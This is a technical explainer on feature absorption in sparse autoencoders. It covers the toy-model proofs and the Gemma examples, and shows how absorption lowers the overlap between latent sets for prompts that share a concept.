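# How feature absorption makes prompts that share a concept look different in sparse-autoencoder feature sets

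## Comparing two prompts by the latents they activate

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into pieces a person can recognise, such as one for French text or one for words that begin with S. A researcher can then list the pieces that each of two prompts activates and measure how far the lists overlap. A high overlap suggests that the model processes the prompts similarly. Feature absorption, a flaw in this breakdown, can make the overlap too low. The piece for a general concept does not activate on some inputs that contain the concept, because a more specific piece already includes the general meaning. Two prompts can therefore share a concept without activating the same piece for it.

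### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. These vectors are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. Researchers often apply sparse autoencoders to the residual stream.

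A feature is a concept that the model represents. The usual working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write the assumption as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation at one token, $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i \geq 0$ is its strength. On a token in a French contract the sum might contain the "French" direction at strength 3 and the "legal text" direction at strength 2, with nearly every other strength at zero.

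A model seems to represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains that this crowding, called superposition, is the suspected reason a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of examining neurons one at a time. Some concepts may not be represented as single directions, though. Bolik and colleagues cite work that found some representations arranged in circles and helices.

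### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the standard form, with an encoder that computes the code and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from it:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

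Each entry of $f(x)$ corresponds to one hidden unit, called a latent. Each latent has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and it has many more latents than the activation vector has entries. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million latents on Google's Gemma 2 models. A latent's pre-activation is the value inside the brackets before $\sigma$ acts on it.

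Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term measures the error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalizes using latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Some versions add terms to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. Nothing in the basic loss refers to the language model's concepts, but researchers hope that training a dictionary to reconstruct activations from few latents will produce latents that match those concepts.

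The function $\sigma$ decides which latents fire, and three versions are common. Suppose that four latents have pre-activations of −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4 at some token:

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | sets negative values to zero | 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | sets values below the threshold to zero | 0, 0, 0.9, 1.4 |
| TopK, k = 1 | keeps the k largest values | 0, 0, 0, 1.4 |

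ReLU autoencoders are usually trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which shrinks every value as well as reducing the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed JumpReLU autoencoders because a latent's pre-activation is often low but still positive when its feature is absent. ReLU keeps these false positives. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them but also makes the latent's value too low whenever it should fire. JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own threshold and sets only the values below it to zero, and the penalty can then apply directly to the number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which needs no penalty because k fixes that number in advance.

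This choice matters for comparing prompts. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends only on its own pre-activation, but under TopK it also depends on the other latents' pre-activations. If the third latent in the table rose to 1.5, for example, the fourth would stop firing even though its own pre-activation had not changed. For its probing experiments, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaced TopK with a JumpReLU threshold after training, which allowed each latent to be computed independently.

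Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and reserve "feature" for the concept inside the language model. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, and many papers still do. The distinction matters here because a latent may match a feature, cover only part of one, mix several, or match nothing in particular.

### Active sets and their overlap

The active set of a token is the set of latents with non-zero values there:

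$$A(x) = \{\, i : f_i(x) > 0 \,\}$$

If latents 3, 17, 40 and 88 fire and no others do, the active set is {3, 17, 40, 88}. The average size of this set over many tokens is the dictionary's L0, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give 20 to 200 as the typical range in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

Jaccard overlap is the number of latents in both active sets divided by the number in either:

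$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of {3, 17, 40, 88} and {17, 40, 95} is 2/5, or 0.4, because the sets share two of their five distinct latents. Two prompts with 20 active latents each that share half of them score only 10/30, or about 0.33. They must share two thirds to reach 0.5.

The measure is symmetric and ignores activation strength, so a latent that barely fires counts as much as one that fires strongly. When one prompt refines the other, a one-sided measure can be more informative. Bolik and colleagues take the latents that are active for a noun on its own and measure what share become inactive when an adjective precedes it.

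### Probes and ablation

Active sets describe the autoencoder's output. To check that output against the language model itself, researchers use two other tools.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on activations with known labels. For example, given activations for thousands of words, each labelled as starting with S or not, it learns a probe direction that separates the two groups. Neuroscientists used such classifiers to decode brain activity before Alain applied the method to artificial networks in 2016, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A k-sparse probe may use only k neurons or latents. With k = 1, it tests whether one latent is enough to identify the concept. Gao and colleagues ran a version of this test on 61 labelled datasets to see whether their dictionaries had recovered the expected features.

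A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it. Ablation tests this by setting a latent's value to zero, letting the model continue, and recording how the output changes. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the first letter of a word and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the wrong ones. If ablating a latent makes that difference fall sharply, the model's answer depended on what the latent contributed.

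### How a comparison runs

A study by Karne (2026), *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, contains a clear example. It pairs an English sentence with a paraphrase of it in Russian, so that the two texts share their meaning but differ in language, script and wording. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each text through the language model and take the residual stream at the chosen token position, here the final token.
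2. Pass that vector through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer.
3. Keep the latents with non-zero values.
4. Compute the Jaccard overlap of the two sets, and compare it with the overlap for unrelated texts.

For the fourth step, Karne gave each sentence a random partner in the same language and script, on an unrelated subject and within three words of its length. The baseline pairs the English sentence with an unrelated Russian one, which keeps the difference in language but removes the shared meaning.

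The overlap is hard to interpret without this baseline. If latents fired at random, two sets of 22 drawn from a dictionary of 16,384 would almost never share a member. But unrelated sentences in Karne's study had an average overlap of 0.13, or about five shared latents for sets of that size. Some latents fire very often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a few respond to more than a tenth of all tokens, although these made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000. Rarer latents can also fire on unrelated texts. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) compares the share of these that still fire on a true paraphrase with the share that fire on a paraphrase of some other text, and the second share is far from zero.

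A yes-or-no criterion would also be fragile if many latents sat just above their thresholds, where a trivial change would switch them off. Karne checked this at one middle layer, where most active latents cleared their thresholds by a fair margin. The median active latent fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6 per cent were within a tenth of theirs.

The result of the comparison depends on which token positions are used. In a left-to-right language model, the final token can draw on everything before it, so its latents summarise the prompt at the point where the model predicts what follows. But they also reflect the last word or punctuation mark, and they can miss a concept that the model represented strongly ten tokens earlier. The alternative is to pool over tokens. Bolik and colleagues take the union of the active sets over the tokens of a target word, placed in a fixed sentence whose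 other tokens they ignore. A union doesn't preserve where each latent fired, and it grows with the number of tokens, so it favours long prompts when taken over whole prompts. Karne compared last-token, mean and max pooling on the same sentences. Max pooling gave overlaps close to 1, and mean pooling varied erratically from layer to layer. Only the last token separated related texts cleanly from the baseline. These were single sentences of about 20 words, so the result may not hold for long prompts.

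When two prompts differ by only a few words, a researcher can compare them at a token they share. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) does this for requests wrapped in a new format or surrounded with irrelevant text. Prompts in different languages often have no such token. The tokeniser in Karne's study produces about 1.2 tokens per English word and 2.3 per Serbian word in Cyrillic, so comparing prompts position by position would not compare the same content.

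### From a missing latent to a missing concept

Researchers compute overlaps because they want to know about concepts, and the step from latents to concepts needs an argument. Take a latent labelled "legal text" that fires on one prompt and not on another. The reasoning goes as follows:

- Suppose that the model represents the concept in both prompts.
- A latent labelled for a concept fires whenever the concept is present.
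- The latent would then appear in both active sets. It is missing from one, so the concept must be missing from that prompt.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the second premise, which is a claim about recall, the share of a concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. The way latents are labeled gives this premise little support. Typically a language model reads the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short description, so the label is based on cases where the latent did fire. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still earned a high score, even though it would lead readers to expect the unit to fire in places where it does not. Karne treats a label as an implicit prediction that the latent will fire on the same content however it is written, and tests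 that prediction.

Absorption undermines the second premise, and a better label would not easily fix the problem. Chanin and colleagues found latents that track a concept on most tokens but fail to fire on seemingly arbitrary ones, such as a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short". The model still represents the concept on those tokens, but a different latent supplies its direction. They concluded that latents may be inherently unreliable as classifiers.

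The problem is hardest when two prompts lead to the same prediction and we want to know whether the model reached it by the same internal route. Matching outputs can't settle this, so the main evidence is which latents are active on each prompt. Mei and Ma study a closely related question. They note that the same request, presented in two ways, can activate different latents, cite absorption as one of the known causes, and ask which of the changes matter downstream. They test this with a linear classifier that was trained to judge the safety of prompts from latent values and then frozen. In Gemma 3 4B, the latents that shifted most consistently moved the classifier's score by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.022 for other latents to which the classifier gave similar weight. Such shifts clearly matter to anything that takes latents as input, but the language model's later layers take the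 activation $x$ instead. Because the dictionary has many more directions than $x$ has dimensions, quite different sets of active latents can add up to nearly the same vector.

Subject-verb agreement illustrates the difficulty. To test interventions on latents, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds 32,000 prompts in which changing a distracting noun does not change the correct verb, with corresponding words at the same token positions. "The key near the cabinet" and "the key near the cabinets" would be such a pair, since both call for "is". Suppose a latent labelled "singular subject" fires on the first but not the second. The overlap score does not distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may have arrived at "is" by another route in the second prompt, or it may have used the same "singular" direction in both, with the dictionary assigning that direction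 to a different latent in the second.

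## What feature absorption is and why training produces it

The "starts with S" latent that fails on "short" is latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues identified it by training a probe for "starts with S" and finding the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. As a classifier of S words, it has an F1 score of 0.81, where a perfect classifier scores 1. F1 combines precision (the share of the tokens it fires on that begin with S) with recall (the share of S tokens it fires on). In a sample prompt with a series of S words, latent 6510 fired on all of them except the token "_short", where the underscore stands for a leading space. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired there instead.

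The gap is in the dictionary and not in the model, because the probe classifies "_short" correctly and the model can spell it. Some simple arithmetic shows where the missing information went. The amount that a latent adds along some direction is its activation multiplied by the part of its decoder column that points that way. Latent 1085's column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is only about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But latent 1085 fires on "_short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words. If latent 6510 has activation $a$ and cosine $c$, and the columns have equal length, the two contributions are

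$$a \times c \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5a \times \tfrac{c}{5} = a \times c$$

So the reconstruction of "_short" contains about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the reconstruction of any other S word, but a different latent contributes that direction.

Chanin and colleagues then ran their first-letter ablation test on "short", one active latent at a time. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the autoencoder did not change the output. Ablating latent 1085 cut the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, the effect disappeared. Latent 1085 presumably also carries information about the meaning of "short", but the model's spelling answer depended on the part that lies along the "starts with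 S" direction.

This is feature absorption, in which the main latent (6510) doesn't fire on a token that carries the parent feature and an absorbing latent (1085) supplies the parent direction instead. One hand-picked token can't show how common the problem is, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption in terms of sets. The inputs that contain the child concept are a subset of those that contain the parent, and absorption occurs when the parent's latent doesn't fire on some part of that subset that has non-zero probability.

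Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, where "math" in a small dictionary becomes "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger one. A reader can recognise each of those latents for what it is. An absorbed parent latent looks like "starts with S" and behaves like "starts with S, with exceptions", and nothing in its strongest examples reveals the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues compare the dictionary a researcher would want with the one that training tends to produce:

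| Dictionary | Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | main | every S word | "starts with S" |
| Separate | specific | "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed | main | S words except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbed | specific | "short" | "short" and "starts with S" |

Both versions reconstruct the activation for "short" equally well. The separate version needs two latents to do it and the absorbed version needs one.

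### Nested features in a toy model

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues built artificial data in which they chose the features themselves. They used four features, whose directions were at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature had a strength of exactly 1 whenever it was present. One feature occurred in 25 per cent of inputs and the other three in 5 per cent each. Each input was the sum of the directions of the features present in it. The team trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and four latents, one for each feature, on 100 million of these inputs.

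When the features occurred independently, training recovered all four perfectly. The team then made one change, which was that one of the rarer features (the child) could occur only when the common feature (the parent) was present. The child still occurred in 5 per cent of inputs, so it was present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences. Training again recovered the two unrelated features. The parent's latent kept the parent's direction in its decoder, but its encoder gained a negative component along the child's direction, which switched the latent off whenever the child was present. The child's latent had both directions in its decoder.

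*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post in which the team describes the same experiment, gives the activations:

| Features present | Main latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.99 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 1.42 |

The value 1.42 is close to $\sqrt{2}$, the length of the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. A latent whose decoder column has length 1 and points along that sum has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ to reproduce it. The child's latent therefore reconstructs the whole activation on its own.

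Nesting has this effect because it removes inputs in which the child occurs without the parent. When the features are independent, these inputs do occur, and a latent that always added the parent's direction along with the child's would reconstruct them badly. A dictionary with only four latents cannot hold both a pure and a mixed version. Without these inputs, mixing the two directions does not increase reconstruction error, so the separate and absorbed dictionaries are equally accurate and differ only in their sparsity penalty.

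A dictionary with more latents than there are features can represent those features incorrectly even when none is nested within another. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post by the same lead author, describes training eight latents on four independent features that each occurred in 20 per cent of inputs. The dictionary learned latents for the individual features, but also one for a combination of two of them. When those two features occurred together, only the combination latent fired. According to the post, it is unlikely that anyone could train a dictionary with more latents than a large language model has features, so this result probably matters more for small models, such as ones that play board games.

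### Why the absorbed dictionary costs less

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss. Write $d_1$ for the parent's direction and $d_2$ for the child's (the paper calls them $f_1$ and $f_2$). Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The proof considers a family of dictionaries that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
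|---|---|---|
| Main | $d_1 - \delta d_2$ | $d_1$ |
| Child's | $d_2$ | $d_2 + \delta d_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$ the two latents are separate, and at $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete. Because the child never occurs alone, only three inputs are possible:

- If neither feature is present, both latents are zero and so is the reconstruction.
- If only the parent is present, the input is $d_1$. The main latent has the value 1, the child's latent has the value 0, and the reconstruction is $d_1$.
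- If both are present, the input is $d_1 + d_2$. The main latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the child's latent has the value 1.

In the last case the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2$$

The terms in $\delta$ cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. The L1 penalty, however, adds up the latents' values. If both features occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum is

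$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, as long as the child feature sometimes occurs. In the toy data, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the sum drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

This argument does not account for the length of the decoder columns. The child's column, $d_2 + \delta d_1$, has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which grows as absorption increases. *Aligned Training* (2026) explains that dividing a latent's values by ten and making its column ten times longer leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the L1 penalty tenfold, so without a constraint the penalty can be made arbitrarily small. Researchers prevent this by either fixing every decoder column at length 1 or multiplying each latent's value by the length of its column when they compute the penalty. The proof does neither, so some of the saving might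 come from the longer column.

The result survives the correction. If the child's column must have length 1, its latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to make the same contribution, and an input with both features costs

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The weighted penalty gives the same value. For an input that contains both features, the costs are:

| $\delta$ | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with columns of length 1 | Active latents |
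|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Full absorption now reduces the sum by about 29 per cent instead of a half, but the sum still falls at every step because its slope, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is always negative. In the toy data, the expected sum now drops from 0.30 to about 0.27.

If the columns have length 1, no exact reconstruction has a smaller sum of activations than full absorption, even outside the family that the proof considers. Each active latent contributes a step whose length is its activation, and the steps together have to reach the point $d_1 + d_2$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. The activations therefore sum to at least $\sqrt{2}$, and full absorption reaches that minimum.

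The proof gives some reason to expect that training will find the absorbed dictionary, though a lower loss doesn't guarantee it. Within the $\delta$ family, every small increase in absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent doesn't have to pass through a region of higher loss to reach the absorbed dictionary. In the toy runs, training does reach it.

The proof also assumes that the features are at right angles, which can't hold for every pair of features in a real model. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes a test with ten features in nine dimensions, where every direction overlaps the others by a cosine of about 0.1. The same pattern appeared with a stronger penalty than before.

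This account also suggests why the exceptions seem arbitrary. A child can absorb its parent's direction only if the dictionary has a latent for that child. A dictionary of 16,000 latents probably has dedicated latents for some S words but not others, and the main latent still has to fire on the words without one. The exceptions would then depend on which specific latents the dictionary contains, which nobody could guess from the main latent's examples.

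Absorption of this kind needs an encoder that differs from the decoder. The main latent's encoder contains $-\delta d_2$ and its decoder does not, so the latent can be inactive on the child while still adding a pure parent direction elsewhere. Forcing the encoder and decoder to share the same weights eliminated absorption in the toy model, including the crowded version. However, *Broken Latents* reports that dictionaries with shared weights, trained on Gemma 2 2B, still showed absorption or something like it. The post offers a possible explanation from another toy model with 20 features and only five latents, where the latents for two children each picked up part of a parent that had no latent of its own.

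### Partial absorption

In the proof every feature has a strength of exactly 1, but in a language model strengths presumably vary with context. Chanin and colleagues tested this by letting the parent's strength vary. (The paper describes the spread as a variance of 0.1 and the blog post as a standard deviation of 0.1.) The main latent now often stayed on, at a low level:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Main latent | Absorbing latent |
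|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is called partial absorption. The absorbing latent's decoder column contains the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so the latent can't adjust the parent's share separately. The main latent makes up the difference. The numbers in the table fit this explanation if the decoder columns have length 1. To supply the child at strength 1 while firing at 1.27, the absorbing latent's column must contain about 0.78 units of the parent for each unit of the child. A parent at full strength then needs another 0.22 from the main latent, and a parent at 0.90 needs another 0.12, as the table shows. At 0.75, the absorbing latent supplies slightly too much. The main latent can't subtract the excess, so it switches off.

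This also explains why absorption stops short of $\delta = 1$ here. A column with equal parts of both directions would add too much of the parent direction whenever the parent was weaker than average, and no latent could correct the excess. Training balances that error against the sparsity penalty.

The main latent is in the active set for only one of the rows at 0.90 and 0.75, although the parent feature is present in both and only slightly weaker at 0.75. A researcher who recorded only which latents fired would see a feature disappear, even though the activation strengths would show a gradual decline.

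The other unrealistic condition is that the child never occurs without the parent. The team relaxed it by letting the child occur alone 5 per cent of the time, with all strengths back at 1:

| Features present | Main latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.95 |

Absorption is weaker when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. By the same arithmetic as before, when both are present, the child's latent supplies about a third of the parent's direction and the main latent supplies the rest. But the child's latent has the same decoder column when the child occurs alone, so it then adds roughly 0.3 of the parent's direction even though the parent is absent, and these occasional errors limit how far absorption can go.

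A stronger penalty can outweigh them. In the blog post's version of the experiment, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 stopped the main latent from firing whenever both features were present. The child's latent fired at 1.40 in those cases, but at only 0.70 when the child occurred alone. If the column holds the two directions in equal parts, as the value of 1.40 suggests, the reconstruction of the child alone was about half child and half parent, even though the parent was absent. Training therefore produced a sparser description of the common input, which contains both features, but a bad reconstruction of the rare input, which contains only the child.

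A strong tendency for features to occur together can therefore be enough for absorption, even without strict nesting. The blog post argues that such tendencies are everywhere in language (dogs are animals, the sky is blue, 3 is a number) and predicts absorption whenever features co-occur. The team's results support a weaker claim, because at the lower penalty the main latent still fired at about two thirds of its normal value.

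### Dictionaries trained without an L1 penalty

The proof does not apply directly to TopK autoencoders, but their fixed number of active latents creates a similar incentive. If one latent can represent both parent and child, another can represent something else, which improves the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues tested a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so that $k$ is an average and individual inputs can use more or fewer latents. They used 12 features at right angles. Ten occurred independently with probability 0.15, the parent occurred with probability 0.4, and the child occurred in 60 per cent of the inputs that contained the parent. The average number of features per input is

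$$10 \times 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 2.14$$

The text of the paper gives $k = 2$. A figure caption gives 12, but that would impose no limit on inputs with at most 12 features. A dictionary with one latent per feature would need slightly more than two active latents on average. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the pair never needs more than one active latent, and the average drops to $1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9$, which is within the budget. The trained dictionary clearly showed absorption.

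The Gemma Scope dictionaries, including the one with latents 6510 and 1085, use JumpReLU, and their penalty is a smoothed count of active latents. For an input with both features, the unsmoothed count stays at two until absorption is complete and then drops to one, as the last column of the cost table shows. A pure count penalty would therefore reward only full absorption, and training would lack the smooth downhill path in the L1 proof. Latent 6510 is evidence that training can still produce absorption.

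Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on a sparsity penalty. They treat a parent concept as present exactly when one of its sub-concepts is. Suppose one latent fires on four breeds of dog. They prove that if an encoder can produce this pattern, another encoder can produce a pattern in which one breed, perhaps the Border Collie, has its own latent and the "dog" latent fires only on the other three. They link such patterns to partial minima, which are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss, and where training can get stuck.

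This helps explain why absorption would persist once it had formed. It is less convincing as an explanation of why absorption forms, because the simplified loss in the theorems counts only inputs with a single active feature. That excludes inputs where parent and child are active together, the inputs on which absorption reduces the number of active latents.

### A cost threshold for the opposite replacement

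Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive an exact threshold for absorption, but they use the word to mean that a general latent replaces specific ones, as when a single "fruit" latent stands for apple, banana and pear. Chanin and colleagues use it to mean that a specific latent fires and the general one doesn't, so the threshold doesn't predict when a latent like 6510 will fail to fire.

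In their model a family of concepts shares a parent direction $v$, and child $i$ has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The vectors $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $v$ and to one another, so $\alpha$ measures how far each child departs from what the family has in common. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions:

$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i$$

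The cost of representing it is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. Zhang and colleagues compare two dictionaries. One has a latent for every child, reconstructs $x$ exactly and costs $\lambda k$. The other has only a parent latent, which costs $\lambda$ but misses everything specific to the children, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

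If $\alpha^2$ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four. A shared latent saves more when more children are present, so a weaker penalty is enough to make it worthwhile. With a single child it saves nothing, so it isn't worthwhile at any penalty.

The same cost function also applies to the dictionary an interpreter would prefer, which has one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$. To reconstruct $x$ exactly, that dictionary needs $k + 1$ active latents. The child latents need only $k$, because each already contains the parent direction. Keeping the parent separate always takes one extra latent, which creates the same incentive as in the toy model of "starts with S". But the theorem does not make this comparison, and Zhang and colleagues state that it does not predict the kind of absorption Chanin and colleagues measure.

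The evidence for the threshold is mixed. On artificial data, the option with the lower loss switched within 15 per cent of the predicted point in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the algebra, because the check computes the same two losses that the algebra compares. Trained TopK dictionaries switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

Before testing a real language model, Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction that, among 50 families of related nouns, those with a higher estimated threshold would be less likely to share one strongest latent. They predicted a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. They attribute much of the failure to family size, since members of a small family agree on a latent more often by chance. They then developed a different measure, based on how closely decoder columns match the family's shared direction and its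 individual members. On held-out families, this measure gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce this result.

The later result supports some relationship between family structure and the dictionary, but it comes from one small model and a measure the team chose after the registered one failed. Nobody yet has a formula that uses the penalty and co-occurrence rates to predict which child features will absorb their parent in a real dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes an open gap between the qualitative findings on absorption and quantitative measurements of such transitions.

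## How absorption removes a shared concept from the overlap

The proof by Chanin and colleagues involves one parent and one child. Comparing two prompts requires a second child, so the calculation below extends their $\delta$ model beyond what appears in their paper.

Suppose that prompt A ends in "short" and prompt B ends in "snake", and that the dictionary has a latent for each word. Write $d_1$ for the direction of "starts with S", $d_2$ for "short" and $d_3$ for "snake". All three have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The activations at the final tokens are

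$$x_A = d_1 + d_2, \qquad x_B = d_1 + d_3$$

Each word's latent absorbs the same share $\delta$ of the parent:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $d_1 - \delta d_2 - \delta d_3$ | $d_1$ |
| "short" | $d_2$ | $d_2 + \delta d_1$ |
| "snake" | $d_3$ | $d_3 + \delta d_1$ |

The main latent has the value $1 - \delta$ on both tokens. Each word's latent has the value 1 on its own word and 0 on the other. In the order main, "short", "snake", the latent values are

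$$f(x_A) = (1-\delta,\ 1,\ 0), \qquad f(x_B) = (1-\delta,\ 0,\ 1)$$

As in the original proof, the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The extension requires the new assumption that the two children never occur on the same token. If they did, full absorption would add the parent's direction twice. Two different words can't occur on the same token, but "tax law" and "contract law", as children of "legal text", could.

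Three measures of similarity between the prompts now behave quite differently:

| $\delta$ | Jaccard overlap | Cosine of latent values | Cosine of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For any $\delta$ below 1, the two active sets share the main latent and contain three distinct latents between them, so the overlap is 1/3. At $\delta = 1$ the main latent stops firing on both tokens and the overlap drops to zero. The cosine of the latent values is

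$$\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{(1-\delta)^2 + 1}$$

so it declines steadily. With decoder columns of length 1, the cosine at $\delta = 0.5$ is 0.17 instead of 0.20, while the Jaccard overlap stays the same. The reconstructions equal the original activations throughout, and their cosine stays at 0.5.

This result does not require the parent and child to have equal strengths. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares a separate and an absorbed dictionary when the parent's strength is a fixed multiple $c$ of the child's. Both reconstruct the same signal, but the absorbed dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, by an amount proportional to $(1 + c) - \sqrt{1 + c^2}$, which is positive for every positive $c$. Overlap can therefore drop without any change in the signal that the dictionary encodes.

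### Thresholds turn partial absorption into disappearance

In the table above, the main latent drops out only at $\delta = 1$ because any positive value counts as firing. In a JumpReLU dictionary, a latent must exceed a positive threshold to fire. If the main latent's threshold is 0.3, it fires only when $1 - \delta$ exceeds 0.3, so the overlap falls to zero from $\delta = 0.7$ onwards. At $\delta = 0.7$, the word latents supply only 70 per cent of the parent's direction, and the reconstruction lacks the rest.

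Ignoring weak activations to reduce noise can cause the same loss. In the toy experiment with a varying parent, a cutoff of 0.15 would keep the main latent in the active set when the parent's strength was 1.00 but remove it at 0.90.

In their proof, Tang and colleagues construct absorption by scaling the parent latent's encoder down until its pre-activation on the weakest sub-concept falls below a threshold, and then giving that sub-concept its own latent. Suppose that a "dog" latent has pre-activations of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on four breeds, with a threshold of 0.5. Multiplying the encoder by 0.8 gives 0.48, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.80, so the latent no longer fires on the first breed. Two prompts about different breeds would then lose "dog" from their overlap if one of them mentioned the first breed, even though both are about dogs.

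In a TopK dictionary, the threshold a latent must pass to fire depends on the values of the other latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examines tokens where a more specific latent fired but the main first-letter latent did not, in dictionaries trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With $k = 20$, the main latent's pre-activation was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. The encoder had therefore detected something related to the letter, but the main latent did not fire because other latents had higher values.

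In dictionaries with $k$ of 80 or more, the main latent's median rank on these tokens was between 500 and 2,900. That put it in the top 1 to 4 per cent of all latents but far below the ones that fired, which suggests that a slightly larger active set would not restore it.

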